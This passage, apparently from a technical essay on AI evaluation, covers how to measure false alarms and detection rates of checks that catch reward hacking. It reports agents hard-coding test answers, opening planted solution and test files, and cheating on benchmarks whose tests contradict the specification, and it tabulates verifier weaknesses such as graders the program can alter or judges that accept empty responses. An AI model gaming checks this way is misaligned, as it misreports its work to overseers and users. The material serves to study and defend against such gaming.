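In software, false alarms often come from tests that check for requirements missing from the instructions. Zeng and colleagues cite a review of SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, in which annotators flagged 61.1% of the sampled tasks for having tests that might reject valid solutions. Adding more tests of that kind would lower the scores of correct programs.

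Unfair tests may also encourage cheating. *EvilGenie* includes nine ambiguous problems, most of which have several correct outputs although the tests accept only one. An agent could hardly pass some of these without cheating. OpenAI's agent hard-coded answers in four of the nine, compared with one of the 145 problems with clear specifications.

An engineer can measure false alarms by running the changed channel on work known to be good. Zeng and colleagues tried every new defense on their reference solutions and on the attack it was meant to stop. One reference solution isn't enough if the task allows several approaches. Beam's developers therefore had an AI agent look for other reasonable readings of a task and, where practical, write a program for one of them to see whether the verifier rejected it. Another agent wrote incomplete programs to see whether the verifier accepted them.

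### Measuring detection with planted flaws

The detection rate, the share of exploits that a check catches, is harder to measure because it requires a set of known exploits, which environments with planted flaws can supply. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* adds a simulated file system to text-based games and puts a solution or a piece of buggy game code in it. The software flags any agent that uses either one. On average, twelve models used one in about 17% of runs.

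Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) did the same with 89 realistic programming tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. They placed each task's solution and tests in a folder named "admin", with a note that the files were for validating the benchmark. The software recorded every time an agent opened these files. When the prompt contained no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the tests in 30 of 87 runs, and in 22 of those it also opened the solution.

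Roth and colleagues used these records to compare models and prompts, but an engineer could also use them to evaluate a check by applying the changed channel to every finished program. The share of flagged runs that fail would estimate the detection rate. The share of unflagged runs that fail although the original channel passed them would estimate the false-alarm rate. This false-alarm estimate would be somewhat too high, because an agent that cheats in some other way leaves no record.

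Estimating the detection rate precisely would take many flagged runs. If a check caught 27 of 30 exploits, its estimated detection rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 74% to 97%. If 90% of honest work also passes the check, the odds that work passing the check is honest could range from about 21 to 1 to about 150 to 1.

Detection also depends on the type of flaw. An agent that reads the tests and stores their answers will probably fail hidden tests, but one that copies the reference solution will pass them, much as the copied answers passed Thaman's check. Hidden tests could therefore detect the first planted flaw often and the second almost never.

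A check that works on planted flaws may also miss flaws that nobody thought to plant. How often models exploit one type of flaw is a poor guide to how often they exploit another. Roth and colleagues ran four models on three benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the specification, all four cheated on at least 78% of the tasks, but none cheated on more than 2% on EvilGenie. GLM-5.2, the model that cheated most often on the researchers' own benchmark, cheated least often on ImpossibleBench.

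### Matching the change to the flaw

Some pairings in the table come from the experiments described so far, and others follow from how the flaw works.

| Where the flaw is | A change that would expose it | A change that would not |
|---|---|---|
| The camera view does not show depth | A second camera at the side | New objects, or another rater watching the same video |
| The reward model overlooks which object the robot moved | Returning the other objects to their places and rescoring | Filming a physical robot in a matching scene |
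| The LLM judge accepts empty responses | A judge that rejects known empty responses | New questions, or another judge with the same weakness |
| The verifier accepts a list of the examples | Renaming the objects and rescoring the old answer | Renaming the objects and letting the model answer again |
| The tests leave out many possible inputs | Tests from another source that cover those inputs | Hidden tests from the same collection |
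| The program can alter the code that grades it | Grading where the program cannot write to the grader or the reward | New programming problems |
| The timing code repeats its inputs | A different input on every timed call | A different computer |
| The agent can read the reference solution | A record of the files it opens | Any number of hidden tests |
| Raters judge before they can know the outcome | Ratings after the outcome is known | More raters with the same information |
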